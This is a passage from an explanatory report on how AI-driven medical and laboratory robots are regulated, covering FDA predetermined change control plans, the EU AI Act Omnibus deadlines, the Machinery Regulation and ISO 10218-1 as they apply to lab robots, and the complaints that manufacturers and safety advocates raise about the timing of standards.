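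Retraining a device's model can require a new application to the FDA if it changes the device significantly. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the FDA can approve planned updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan, and it finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely effect on safety. In a plan to retrain a vessel detector for new endoscopes, for example, the manufacturer would specify which images it will add, which test set it will use and how many vessels the new version must find. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. The plan would not cover letting the robot cut near the vessels by itself, because that would be a different use of the device.

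These plans deal with the regulatory delay, but each new version still needs enough test cases to support its claimed error rate. If developers reuse the same test set for ten updates, they may choose versions that happen to suit it, so a good plan also provides for fresh test data.

In Europe, the Omnibus left medical devices in Section A of the AI Act's list, so the Act's high-risk duties will apply to them directly. The duties for AI in such products now start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where the Act's duties may be limited because product law already gives equal protection.

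A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the starting date can keep selling that model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A surgical robot introduced in July 2028 could be on sale for years before it has to comply. The Omnibus does not settle whether retraining the network while keeping the same cameras and arms is a significant change.

### Laboratory robots

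Several sets of rules apply to laboratory robots, and none was written for learned manipulation. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". This exclusion would normally cover a rig that chemists build for a single project, but not a commercial arm that moves vials every day. A laboratory that builds a permanent robot for its own use counts as the robot's manufacturer.

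A general requirement that the control system prevent any "piece held by the machinery" from falling or being ejected comes close to regulating a learned grasp. Read literally, it means a robot must never drop a vial, which no learned policy can guarantee. But where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the regulation requires only that the design come as close as possible. A manufacturer could cite a measured drop rate, a force sensor that detects a bad grip and a tray that contains spills, though the regulation sets no acceptable drop rate.

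ISO 10218-1 covers laboratories as industrial environments, but it excludes hazards from handling dangerous loads, such as acids and bases, and from potentially explosive surroundings. If a robot arm carries tert-butyllithium, the standard helps the manufacturer keep the arm from hitting a chemist, but it does not address the fire that would start if the vial broke.

Workplace law makes employers responsible for managing chemical hazards. Under the EU's directives on work equipment and chemical agents, employers must assess the risks and reduce them, if possible by using a less dangerous substance. In the United States, OSHA's laboratory standard requires a written chemical hygiene plan with procedures for hazardous work. An inspector will want to see the assessment, the procedures and the training records. These rules apply however the robot was programmed, but they do not specify a test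 for a learned policy or require employers to repeat the assessment specifically because someone has retrained it. A careful laboratory would add that requirement to its own plan.

### Complaints from both sides

Manufacturers' main concern is timing. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of a meeting on 27 April, records stakeholders' concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new requirements, especially for AI and cybersecurity. The Commission was reviewing about 670 standards and planned to add restrictions where they did not cover new requirements such as those on AI. Stakeholders suggested that the Commission adopt the most restrictive option when reviewers disagree about a standard, so that manufacturers at least get a decision. Many position papers included requests to delay the cybersecurity rules,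 but the Commission did not foresee a delay.

Certificates already issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire. Where the new rules require an AI assessment, a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate for that part alone.

On the safety side, EUROGIP accepts the Omnibus's stated aim of reorganising the AI duties without removing them, but warns that its effect will depend on what the Commission puts in the later acts. Stefano Boy, an Italian labour inspector who sat on the Commission's machinery expert group until 2023, is more critical. In an article he co-wrote, he concludes that the law's treatment of new technologies "leaves room for confusion" and distances it from its main purpose, the safety of machines. His criticism carries some weight because he now chairs the group where national authorities coordinate their enforcement of machinery law.

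The manufacturers have a fair complaint, because in January they will face a compulsory assessment for a category that nobody has officially defined, with no harmonised standard for passing it. But delaying the assessment would also delay outside scrutiny of networks that control whether a robot arm stops for a person. The Commission could address much of the complaint without waiting for a finished standard by stating in its guide whether frozen models belong to the category.
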